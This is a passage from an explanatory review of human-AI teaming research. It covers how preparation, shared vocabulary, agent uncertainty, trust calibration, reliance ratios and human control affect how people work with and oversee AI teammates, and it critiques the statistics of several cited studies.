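The differences in scores and quiz results weren't statistically significant. Situation awareness was also similar across the groups, but the test may have been a poor match for what the document taught. Its questions included where the two aircraft were and how much damage they had taken, and knowing the AI's decision rules wouldn't help much with those. Questions about what the AI would do next would have been more revealing. Bowers and colleagues say they "refute" the hypothesis that preparation raises scores, but that claim is too strong for groups of 20 whose scores varied so much.

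Preparation did change how people used the AI. Both prepared groups were quicker to send it after the weapons, a sensible choice because its aircraft was tougher. The third group moved towards the same strategy in later rounds. People who had read the document often went further and left all the dangerous work to the AI. This usually earned them about 1,300 points, but they lost any chance of a large bonus for finishing early because the AI couldn't identify every weapon in time by itself.

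People who had practised with the AI were more willing to let it choose its own priorities, particularly in the first two rounds. Several people in the other groups avoided that setting because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment during a scored round. But the people who had practised also reported significantly more effort and frustration.

In interviews, 23 participants said it helped to know how the AI made decisions, and 13 mentioned its strengths and weaknesses. Most found the exact formulas behind its priorities too complex to use while playing. Eight of the 20 who read the document needed a round or two before they could apply it. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free experimentation, but they didn't test the combination.

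Seven of the 60 participants micromanaged the AI, sending it from point to point with so many commands that they neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or failed the round. Other participants never sent a command. Overall, how much control people exercised made no significant difference to the score, but for the seven, every command took attention from a job that only they could do. The bus analyst would make the same mistake if she supervised the cleaning of every file and never phoned the depots.

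### An AI's words in human conversation

An AI can also affect what people tell each other. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 97 people answered customer complaints with help from a version of ChatGPT instructed to be either warm or formal. Each participant then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

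People doing the same task will use many of the same words regardless of what ChatGPT shows them. To allow for this, the researchers compared each participant's speech with the words ChatGPT had shown that participant and with the words it had shown someone in the other group. An average utterance contained 3.00 words that ChatGPT had shown the speaker and 2.79 that it had shown the other person. The difference was statistically significant but small. The paper describes it as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, but these averages imply about one extra word in every five utterances.

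A second experiment looked at teams, because the interviewer in the first wasn't a teammate. Twenty teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a puzzle while a voice assistant played recorded messages. The assistant was either helpful or unhelpful, and had either a human or a robotic voice. After it used a particular term for a central part of the puzzle, teams used that term more often when they mentioned that part, by about 6 percentage points. The rise was about 15 points with a helpful assistant and a human voice, and roughly zero with an unhelpful, robotic one. Teams also talked more about what the assistant had just mentioned, even though 77% of participants didn't regard it as a member of the team.

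Riedl and colleagues also report an effect on the teams' shared mental models, but their statistics are inconsistent. They give *F*(3, 65) = 5.5 with *p* = 0.041, whereas that value of *F* corresponds to a *p* of about 0.002. Every team also had an assistant, so the experiment compares different assistants and doesn't show how adding an AI affects a team. The researchers think other kinds of communication, such as printed instructions, would probably influence people's language too.

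A common vocabulary makes coordination easier, but a term can imply something no one has tested. If the bus agent labels the March dip "strike losses" in its charts, the analyst may use the phrase on the phone and the depot managers may repeat it to her. By Thursday everyone would seem to agree that a strike caused the dip, although they would all be repeating the agent's untested label.

### When the agent's plans and goals change

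Theories of team awareness assume that teammates can correct their pictures of the work by comparing them. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that open-ended agents put this assumption under strain. The same researchers had extended the theory to AI agents in their 2025 review. They now distinguish three kinds of uncertainty:

- *Trajectory uncertainty* concerns what the agent does during a task. The bus agent may drop one statistical method halfway through a run and start another.
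- *Epistemic uncertainty* concerns what it produces. Its explanation of the dip may be fluent but have little evidence behind it.
- *Regime uncertainty* concerns what governs its behaviour from one task to the next. An update, a new tool or a changed memory may make it treat the same request differently next week.

They conclude from these that familiar remedies can backfire. Poorly grounded explanations may lead people to accept an agent as a teammate. Repeated updates may make the person's and the agent's understanding of the situation diverge further. And a team may share an understanding of the work while the person no longer has real oversight of it.

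These conclusions come from theoretical argument, not an experiment. The paper is a commentary, although its abstract introduces them with "we find". The experiments on drone crews, aircraft and puzzles don't test them either, because their AI teammates followed fixed rules or a script, or were played by a human. The closest evidence is that drone crews got worse at overcoming the pilot's failures as they gained experience. This suggests that repeated interaction doesn't always correct people's understanding of a teammate, but the pilot in that experiment wasn't changing its own goals.

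Some of the strain is a matter of how often the agent's plans change. Suppose that the bus agent changes its plan at random, on average *λ* times an hour, and that the analyst reads the log every *T* hours. The chance that her picture is still correct *t* hours after a check is e^(−*λt*), so on average she knows the current plan for this share of the time:

(1 − e^(−*λT*)) / (*λT*).

If the agent changes its plan once an hour, she knows the current plan 88% of the time if she checks every 15 minutes, 63% if she checks every hour and 25% if she checks every four hours. One remedy, already present in the older theories, is for the agent to message her whenever its plan changes.

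Regime uncertainty is harder to deal with because the agent may have no change to report. If the supplier updates the model on Wednesday night, the agent could follow the same plan and write the same kind of log on Thursday, but make different mistakes. A document like the one Bowers and colleagues gave their participants would then be out of date, and the analyst would have no reason to suspect that it was.

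## How trust in an AI teammate is measured and calibrated

The analyst's trust in the bus agent depends on what she observes, so if she doesn't notice an update, her trust can lag behind the agent's real reliability for a long time. The gap is also hard to measure because what people say about an AI is only loosely related to how they use its output.

### The trust loop

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe trust and reliance as a loop. With the bus agent, it would run like this:

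1. The analyst starts with beliefs about the agent, which come from office gossip, the supplier's description and her general tendency to trust machines.
2. Those beliefs shape her trust.
3. Her trust affects whether she intends to use the agent. Her workload, her confidence in her own work, the risk and the effort of setting the agent up also affect this.
4. She then relies on it or doesn't. A tight deadline can stop her from using an agent that she trusts.
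5. If she relies on it, she sees how it performs, and her beliefs change.

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (how well the automation works), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). A new agent has no track record, so people may have to base their trust on its purpose. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high purpose-based trust.

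In research by Lee and Moray, trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually, roughly along an exponential curve. In a simple version of their model, each result that the analyst observes moves her trust *T*, on average, a fixed share *k* of the way towards the agent's current accuracy *P*. After *n* results her trust is

*P* + (*T* − *P*)(1 − *k*)^*n*.

Suppose the update lowers the agent's accuracy from 90% to 60%, and *k* is one fifth. Her trust falls to about 70% after she checks five results and about 63% after she checks ten. If she checks only one result in ten, the agent will have produced 100 results by the time her trust reaches 63%. If she checks none, her trust stays at 90%.

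The loop can also keep trust low, because people who distrust an agent don't use it and so don't see it improve. This is a bigger problem when people can't observe how well the automation works without using it. An analyst can ignore software that highlights suspicious records and still notice that it is usually right, but if she runs an analysis herself, she can't see how well an agent would have done it. Lee and See think this loop may partly explain why trust didn't fully recover in Lee and Moray's research when the automation became reliable again. It could also lead two similar people to very different levels of trust, if one is just trusting enough to try the agent and the other isn't.

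People monitor automation less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

An analyst who forms a single opinion of an agent whose reliability differs by task can misjudge it even if she checks plenty of results. Lee and See therefore consider the *specificity* of trust as well as its calibration. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions or moments. In the earlier complaints example, the agent got 95% of routine complaints right and 60% of unusual ones, or 84.5% overall. An analyst who expects 84.5% accuracy on every complaint is right on average, but she underrates the agent by about 10 points on routine complaints and overrates it by about 25 on unusual ones,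 where her own judgement would be most useful.

Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* that a driver's experience with automation should be measured by the range of situations the driver has met, not by distance driven. They describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers drove the same route ten times over two months using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. According to Walker and colleagues, drivers tend to forget limitations they have read about but never met on the road. Steady trust may therefore mean only that the driver has met no new situations recently.

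### What people say and what they do

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system were more likely to follow its recommendations. The correlation was moderate, at 0.425, so reported trust accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Some of the rest is probably measurement error, and some must come from other influences, such as workload and self-confidence. An office that surveyed its staff about their trust in the bus agent would therefore learn fairly little about how they use it.

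Trust can also be measured by whether people check an AI's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing views, such as their prior trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself.

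Neither habit helps people much in deciding which answers to check, and people who never check also get no feedback that could correct their trust. Half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm conversational style, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who used a neutral one. Consulting a second AI was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web search was not. Participants chose their own sources, so those who consulted a second AI may have differed in other ways.

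Trust also seems to work somewhat differently with an AI teammate than with a human one. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand a pump to an automatic controller or to someone they thought was another operator. The same software controlled the pump in both cases. Trust dropped quickly with either partner when the pump's performance declined, but it was more closely tied to the decision to delegate when participants thought the partner was a machine. When they thought the partner was human, they also delegated more if they believed they themselves seemed untrustworthy.

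One possible reason is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when they use a machine. Lee and See also cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids but neglected them more than human ones, so a researcher using only a questionnaire would have predicted the opposite.

### Two ratios of appropriate reliance

How often someone follows an AI doesn't show whether they rely on it well, because following it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios to measure appropriate reliance, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes. Both ratios compare the answer a person gives alone with the answer they give after seeing the AI's advice.

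- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person ends up right.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person's final answer is still right.

Suppose the analyst and the agent each judge 100 complaints, and she then sees its answers and makes the final decisions.

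| At first | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 |
| Only the agent right | 30 | 24 |
| Only the analyst right | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

Her relative AI reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. She finishes with 78 right answers, which is 18 more than she got alone but 2 fewer than the agent's 80.

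It would be easy to conclude that she has no idea when to trust the agent, but she does better than chance. If she had accepted its advice at random in 80% of their disagreements, she would have switched correctly in 24 cases and held correctly in only two, for a total of 76. In general, random acceptance gives two ratios that add up to 100%, and hers add up to 120%. She still falls short of the agent because the cases in which only the agent is right outnumber those in which only she is right by three to one. Her total is

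50 + 30 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance).

Raising her relative AI reliance by ten points would therefore gain her three correct answers, while raising her relative self-reliance by ten points would gain her only one. If she switched at the same rate, she would have to keep her own answer in seven of the ten cases to beat the agent, which would give her a score of 81. If she chose correctly every time in both kinds of disagreement, she would score 90.

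An office can calculate the ratios only if it knows the correct answers and the analyst commits to a view before she sees the advice, as in the AI-follow pattern. It also needs many cases, since her 40% comes from only ten disagreements and has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The ratios don't apply when she lets the agent act without seeing its answer, because she has no advice to accept or reject.

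### Trivia teams that could mute an AI or take its advice

A person deciding whether to let an AI agent act unseen has only the agent's record to go on, but a person deciding whether to accept a suggestion on the screen can examine the answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed the same people making both kinds of decision. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents over 24 games. Before playing, each team picked two agents, knowing only their nicknames and how they had done in earlier rounds.

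The games alternated between two kinds of question. In a *tossup*, any player, human or AI, could buzz in while the moderator was still reading. An early wrong answer cost five points and barred the whole team from answering that question. A team could then mute an AI for the rest of the game. One team did so after its agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. The agent had buzzed in after only the start of the clue, which described a man with a large head and a colourful top hat.

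A team that won a tossup went on to a three-part *bonus*. The human players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave their final answer. They saw answers even from agents they had muted, so a team could distrust an agent's buzzing and still use its answers on the bonus.

Muting mostly paid off. Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have with their agents always active, and that these teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone with perfect foresight. But only 9% of mutings came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, often after the agent had already cost the team points, and 18% came too early, by 9.8 questions on average in a game of 20. (The paper also says that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early. That can't be right, because the early mutings alone would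 make the average less than two questions early, and the late ones would pull it the other way.)

The results for the bonus questions look much better.

| Bonus questions | Share |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer right | 42.8% |
| Answer of a randomly chosen AI right | 59.4% |
| Team's final answer right | 81.7% |
| Under-reliance: team was wrong, an AI had the right answer, and the team didn't switch | 3.9% |
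| Over-reliance: team gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one | 1.7% |

Gor and colleagues report slightly lower error rates, 3.7% and 1.5%, in the conference proceedings abstract. Both versions probably make the teams look better than Schemmer's ratios would. A team that switched from one wrong answer to another doesn't count as under-relying, even if the other AI had the right answer. The denominators are also puzzling. The paper gives 998 chances to under-rely and 666 to over-rely, or 1,664 in total, but a team's first answer is either wrong or right, so the total can't exceed the study's 1,440 answers. The accuracy figures imply only about 550 answers for which an AI was right and the team was wrong. If the teams under-relied on 39 of those, as 3.9% of 998 suggests, the under-reliance rate would be about 7%.

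Still, the teams tended to make different errors in the two decisions. When deciding whether to let an AI act unseen, they usually trusted it for too long. When they could read its answer, they rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. A single trust score for each team would not have shown this difference.

Teams were worst at using advice when one AI repeated their mistake and the other had the right answer. They kept their wrong answer in 64.5% of these cases, compared with 2.0% when no AI agreed with them. The 64.5% is based on only 31 cases, and the proceedings give 60.7%. Gor and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, which may well be part of the explanation. But when a team and an AI make the same mistake, the wrong answer is probably very tempting, which would make the right one harder to accept even without confirmation bias. The study was observational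 and didn't vary the advice, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Players did get better at picking the right AI when the AIs disagreed, from 27.1% of cases to 75.0% over the rounds. Some of this gain may be due to the question themes, which also changed between rounds. But a trust loop with quick feedback should produce such a gain, and these teams could watch the agents succeed and fail all afternoon. The bus analyst, by contrast, may wait weeks to learn whether the agent was right about the strike.

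### Confidence scores and explanations

Designers often try to calibrate trust by showing how confident the AI is or why it gave an answer. In the tournaments, confidence scores were a poor guide when the AIs disagreed. Teams that chose an answer by its confidence score were right 54.5% of the time, while those that used their own knowledge were right 90.9% of the time. The first figure rests on only about 11 cases, but there is good reason to expect the problem because different people had built the agents, and a score of 90% from one might not mean the same as 90% from another.

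Even an accurate score gives the analyst only half of what she needs, because she also has to judge her own chances of being right, which people did poorly in the image experiments by Fügener and colleagues. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to estimate the person's chances as well. Their task was to predict from details such as a person's job whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The software:

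1. collected a participant's predictions for a few cases;
2. inferred the rules the participant seemed to follow, and let the participant correct them;
3. applied those rules to past cases similar to the new one, and counted how often they gave the right answer.

This gives an estimate of how likely the participant is to be right about the new case, which the software can compare with the AI's confidence. In an experiment with 293 people, three ways of using this comparison all led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. One of them was to display both numbers. People's impressions of the process hardly differed, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the benefit. The method needs past cases with known answers and a person whose reasoning fits a few rules, so it suits complaints about late buses better than the cause of the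 March dip.

Explanations have worked less well. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used Schemmer's ratios and found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed the important features. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. People apparently became more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right. In the complaints example, that would still help the analyst because the agent is right in most of their disagreements, but it would hurt her if the agent were worse.

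*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly reports that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the increase in following advice didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that wasn't significant. If the AI is right more than half the time, following its advice more often, whether it is right or wrong, raises the score even if people don't get better at spotting bad answers.

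People may misplace their trust partly because of what they look for in an explanation. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations in their tournaments. Players favoured explanations that contained quotation marks or resembled the wording of the question, but these features were weak signs of a correct answer. A better sign was whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question, as rated by a language model. Citing specific clues was associated with both correctness and players' trust. The bus agent could apply this by citing the 300 dropped records, which the analyst can look up, instead of describing its method in general terms.

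### Prompts when someone seems to trust too much

A permanent display is easy to ignore. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested prompts that appear only when a person seems to trust the automation too much. In an online simulation, 116 participants flew a drone along a road with 30 checkpoints. At each one, they either let the drone inspect the surface for potholes or looked at the picture themselves. The drone's inspection was 90% reliable in good weather but only 50% reliable in bad weather, while the researchers designed the pictures so that people would get more than 75% right. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

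Trust is hard to observe, so the software inferred it from choices. It treated participants as over-trusting if they chose the automatic inspection when they would probably have done better themselves, and had done the same at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Then it gave one of four prompts, depending on the participant's group:

- a red warning triangle;
- a falling tone;
- a written message that the choice might not be a good idea;
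- a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes.

People who got no prompts kept using the automatic inspection in bad weather, despite the indicator. The prompts significantly changed what people chose, but only one of the four prompted groups was significantly better than the unprompted group at telling potholes from intact road. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that prompts can interrupt a habit than that they improve inspections.

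Applying this in an office would be difficult, because the software would need an estimate of how reliable both the agent and the analyst are at any given moment. The researchers knew the drone's reliability because they had set it. An agent that could detect when its accuracy had dropped below the analyst's could pass her the case instead of prompting her, as in learning to defer. The argument for a prompt is that it leaves the decision with her. Inferring trust from behaviour also confuses trust with reliance, which Lee and See separate. An analyst who accepts the agent's answer because she is tired, knowing it may be wrong, would get a warning about trusting it too much when she needs a break or help from a colleague.

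### Apologies, and how closely the teammates work together

How much trust should return after an error depends on whether the fault is passing or lasting. According to Lee and See, trust declines and then recovers after a passing fault, but after a lasting one it declines until people understand the fault and learn to work around it. An apology that restores trust completely would suit a passing fault, but after a lasting one it would lead people to make the same mistake again.

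*The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams* (Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research on how machines can repair trust. The usual methods are apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Results are mixed, and some studies found no effect or even harm. Apologies have worked best overall, and adding an explanation can make them more effective.

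Their own experiment looked at whether recovery depends on how closely the person and the machine work together. Eighty people took part in a simulated search and rescue with a software agent called RescueBot, under one of four arrangements:

- each could do everything alone;
- RescueBot removed obstacles and the person rescued victims;
- they could work alone or together, but working together was four times faster;
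- they had to do everything together.

RescueBot gave participants advice about approaching rain three times, and they rated their trust in it after each piece of advice. The second time, the advice was wrong, and anyone who followed it and stayed outside lost ten points. RescueBot then admitted the mistake, explained that it had predicted light rain instead of heavy, and apologized. Its third piece of advice was right.

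After RescueBot's mistake, trust returned to its original level only under the two arrangements without joint work. However, trust had the strongest correlation with RescueBot's actual trustworthiness in the teams that worked jointly. By the end, one of its three pieces of advice had been wrong, so someone who trusted it as much as before the mistake had arguably learned too little. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that joint work makes calibration more accurate, but three pieces of advice are very few to judge that on. Every participant also got the apology and the explanation, so the experiment can't show what either contributed.

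For the bus project, the explanation seems more useful than the expression of regret. If the agent reports that it dropped every record without a stop number, the analyst can trust it less on the two newest routes and as much as before on the other ten. She couldn't make that distinction if the agent said only "I am sorry for the error."

### Medics and an AI that shares their priorities

All these measures of calibration assume that someone can eventually determine the right answer. In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials on choosing which casualties to treat first, a decision that has no correct answer. The trials used methods from In the Moment, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to investigate whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI whose priorities match their own.

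Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how researchers used desktop scenarios, and then virtual reality, to find out how each medic weighed certain considerations. These included whether to treat an injured attacker or a victim first, the length and quality of life a patient could expect, and whether to favour someone from a similar military background. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or didn't. Participants reviewed its decisions and said whether they would trust that "medic" enough to delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

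Dstl hopes that greater confidence in delegating will let medics triage and treat larger groups faster, but its notice gives no results. The trials concern what Lee and See call the purpose side of trust, which between people includes shared values. The researchers can find out whether medics delegate more to an AI that resembles them, but they can't determine whether the medics are right to do so, because reliance ratios can't be calculated in these trials.

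Similarity could even lead people to check an AI less carefully. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, and the trivia teams were most stubborn when an AI shared their mistake. For example, a medic who underestimates a certain kind of injury might especially trust an AI that does the same.

Hiding the AI's identity kept the medics' opinions of AI from affecting their choices, but it also meant that the trials measured willingness to delegate to an apparent colleague. The pasteurisation experiment suggests that people may decide differently when they know they are handing control to a machine and will have to answer for the result. Telling half of the medics beforehand that they would be delegating to an AI would show how much that knowledge matters.

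## Whether people trust an AI more when they can control it

A medic may be more willing to delegate to an AI that she can stop. But she may be counting on herself to catch its mistakes, so her willingness wouldn't show that she thinks better of the AI. Control might increase her trust in the AI, her use of it, or both, and whether it should is a separate question. Most studies measure only one of these.

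### What control is worth

Suppose the bus agent writes short notices for the depots. It gets 10% of them wrong, and each wrong notice costs the office $100, so the expected loss is $10 per notice. The analyst then starts reading every notice before it goes out. Each check costs $1 of her time, and she catches 70% of the errors. A colleague who does the same job feels just as much in control but catches only 20%.

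If the agent errs in a share *p* of cases, an error costs *L*, the reader catches a share *c* of the errors and a check costs *k*, the expected loss per notice is

*p*(1 − *c*)*L* + *k*.

| Who checks | Agent's error rate | Expected loss per notice | Errors caught per 100 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $10 | 0 |
| The analyst | 10% | $4 | 7 |
| Her colleague | 10% | $9 | 2 |

The analyst's control is a good reason to give the agent more work, but it doesn't make the agent more reliable. Suppose writing a notice by hand costs $6 and never produces an error. The analyst should then delegate, because she would lose only $4 per notice, but her colleague shouldn't, because she would lose $9. If the colleague wrongly believes that she catches 70% of the errors, she will delegate too, because she expects to lose only $4. Delegating would make sense for her only if she caught more than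 half of the errors.

Real control could even lower trust. If the analyst and her colleague learn about errors only by catching them, the analyst sees seven errors per 100 notices and her colleague sees two. The analyst may conclude that the agent is right 93% of the time, and her colleague may conclude 98%. The analyst would then score lower on a trust questionnaire, even though she has the better reason to delegate.

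The office could measure the gap between each woman's felt control and her controllability. It would ask each woman how many of 40 planted errors she expects to catch, add the errors to the notices, and compare her guess with the number she catches. With 40 errors, a catch rate of 70% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish the analyst's catch rate from her colleague's.

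### Cooking with an adjustable partner

People seem to prefer an AI they can adjust. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) tested this in *Controllable Complementarity* with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a person and an AI each move a chef around a shared kitchen. Together they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. The 116 participants earned a bonus for each dish.

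Each participant played with three versions of the same AI. With the adjustable version, participants could encourage or discourage two of its habits, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot, or leave them neutral. The other two versions had fixed settings, which participants could see in one but not in the other. After each round, participants rated their partner on a 21-step scale. The table shows how many steps higher they rated the two versions with visible settings than the one with hidden settings, after allowing for the number of dishes delivered.

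| Partner's settings | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Visible and adjustable | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Seeing the settings was apparently enough to make the partner seem predictable. Ratings of predictability differed by only 0.01 steps between the two versions with visible settings, after adjustment for how well the partner seemed to follow them. Being able to change the settings made the partner seem more enjoyable and more effective, raising the effectiveness rating by about as much as 1.2 extra dishes would have. In all five kitchens, the statistical analysis also predicted that most people would choose the adjustable partner for a final round.

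None of this measured trust, because a person can enjoy directing a partner without expecting it to do well on its own. The final choice measures only which AI people preferred to use, since they couldn't choose to cook without one.

Control also seemed to make people less forgiving. Participants rated the partner as less effective when it seemed to depart from its settings, and their ratings fell about a third faster when they had chosen those settings themselves. An agent that lets the analyst choose a setting and then doesn't follow it may therefore annoy her more than one that offers no choice.

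Participants didn't always use their control to raise the score. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one habit and discourage the other, although different settings would have earned as much or more. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people value predictability over results. But participants had only three rounds per kitchen to try the nine combinations of settings, so many may not have known which was best.

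Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey similarly concluded in 2018 that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. Someone who may move a forecast by only a few points can't repair one that is wrong by 30, so she has little real control. If being able to make such small changes still makes her much more willing to use the algorithm, the feeling of control is probably part of the reason. However, willingness to use an algorithm is a measure of reliance rather than trust.

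### Starting with less control

Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) describe two views of how control relates to trust. In the first, people want control over an AI because they don't trust it, so more trust would mean less control. The second comes from Castelfranchi and Falcone, who argue that control and trust can be complementary when trust is defined more broadly. The depot notices fit both views. The analyst checks because she doesn't fully trust the agent, and checking lets her trust the notices that reach the depots.

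Hastie and colleagues asked 25 people to deal with an emergency on a simulated oil rig within three minutes. Participants worked through a talking robot assistant, run partly by a hidden experimenter, that directed a team of walking, driving and flying robots. In the high-control version, participants chose which robots to send and where. In the low-control version, the assistant proposed each action and participants agreed to it. Everyone tried both versions, with half starting on each, and filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire after each one.

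Trust didn't differ significantly between high and low control. The researchers then compared people by which version they had tried first, and found a difference on one item. The median error rate people expected from the assistant was 10% among those who started with low control and 20% among those who started with high control. The paper concludes from this that people are more likely to have higher trust overall if they start by handing over control.

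That conclusion is much too strong. If order had no effect and the 14 items were independent, at least one would still show a "significant" difference about half the time. The reported test statistic, 429.5, is also larger than is possible with 25 responses, so the analysis apparently treated each person's two questionnaires as if they came from different people.

The idea behind the result is still reasonable. The researchers suggest that the assistant showed novices which actions work, so the novices could take over with confidence. But this effect would depend on watching the assistant succeed, and watching it fail should have the opposite effect. Hastie and colleagues also expect that experts may prefer a high level of control throughout.

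### Feeling in control

Surveys can directly measure how much control people feel they have, but not how much they actually have. Gong and Gong (2026), in *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents*, surveyed 312 people in China who had recently used AI to develop software but weren't professional developers. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they could interrupt the agent at any time, change parts of its results and control the final outcome. They also rated how reliable its output was and how much they trusted the agent.

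The researchers tested whether people who feel in control of an agent see it as more reliable and therefore trust it more. The link from felt control to perceived reliability had a standardised coefficient of 0.091, and the link from perceived reliability to trust had one of 0.716. The strength of the whole route is the product of the two, which the researchers reported as 0.066, with a 95% interval from −0.0003 to 0.1352. It narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). The routes to trust from understanding the agent's reasoning and from feeling that the agent shared one's goals were stronger, at 0.431 and 0.341 respectively.

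Felt control and trust were still related. Their correlation of 0.232 was weak, but more than three times as strong as the indirect path through reliability. The analysis reports no direct path between them, so we can't tell from it what explains the rest of the connection.

The correlation between felt control and perceived reliability was 0.006, so people who felt more in control did not rate the agent's output as more reliable. Likewise, feeling in control should not make the analyst see her notices as more reliable. Gong and Gong offer a similar explanation, that control may increase people's confidence in their own ability to manage the outcome more than their confidence in the AI. They add that having to intervene constantly could remind people that the system needs watching.

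The survey measured trust and control at the same time, so trust may have led people to feel in control instead of the other way round. One of the three trust statements was about relying on the agent's recommendations, so the measure mixed trust, an attitude, with reliance, a behaviour. Participants answered about their own tools and tasks, so someone who felt in control may have had a better agent, an easier task or a mistaken idea of their influence.

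### Editing an agent's plans and approving its actions

An agent that acts in several steps gives people more chances to intervene. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a repair and planning a trip. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time. It ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in use in 2026.

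The experiment varied two kinds of control separately, which made four groups. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent started, while others had to accept it. Separately, some could approve, correct or replace each action while the agent worked, and the rest saw only the outcome. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could intervene during the work, 114 did so at least once.

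Neither kind of control significantly changed how much people said they trusted the agent. Control also did not improve calibration, measured as how often participants trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. For each task, they said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and the average calibration score was 50% or 51% in every group. The agent had written good plans for three tasks and flawed ones for the other three, so in the groups that couldn't edit plans, a person who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 50%.

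On the tasks with flawed plans, participants' trust matched the plan's quality only 3% to 27% of the time, depending on the task and group. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that the flawed plans were plausible enough to mislead people. Participants who had more experience with automatic assistants reported trusting this one more, but their trust matched its results slightly less well.

Control had mixed effects on the results, as these shares of correct outcomes show.

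| Task | No control | Control over actions | Control over plan | Control over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Change a weekday alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the agent had combined two exchanges into one step of the plan and then carried out only one of them. Participants could fix this only by editing the plan, and most of those who were able to edit it didn't fix the error. In the trip task, the plan was good, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Control over actions raised the share of correct trips from 6% to 23%, which means it corrected about 18% of the trips that would otherwise have failed. These participants were much more like the analyst's colleague, who catches 20% of errors,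 than like the analyst.

They also damaged some good work. In the alarm task, the agent's plan was right from the start, and letting people edit it lowered the share of correct outcomes from about 92% to about 78%, a loss of roughly one correct result in seven. The earlier formula leaves out such damage. If a spoiled notice does as much harm as any other wrong one, the analyst would cancel the whole benefit of her checks by spoiling one correct notice in 15.

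People who could intervene also reported a heavier mental load, and being involved lowered their confidence in their decisions. Adding controls may therefore not always make people feel more in control. For example, a person who has to edit a plan she only half understands may feel less in charge than one who just presses "start".

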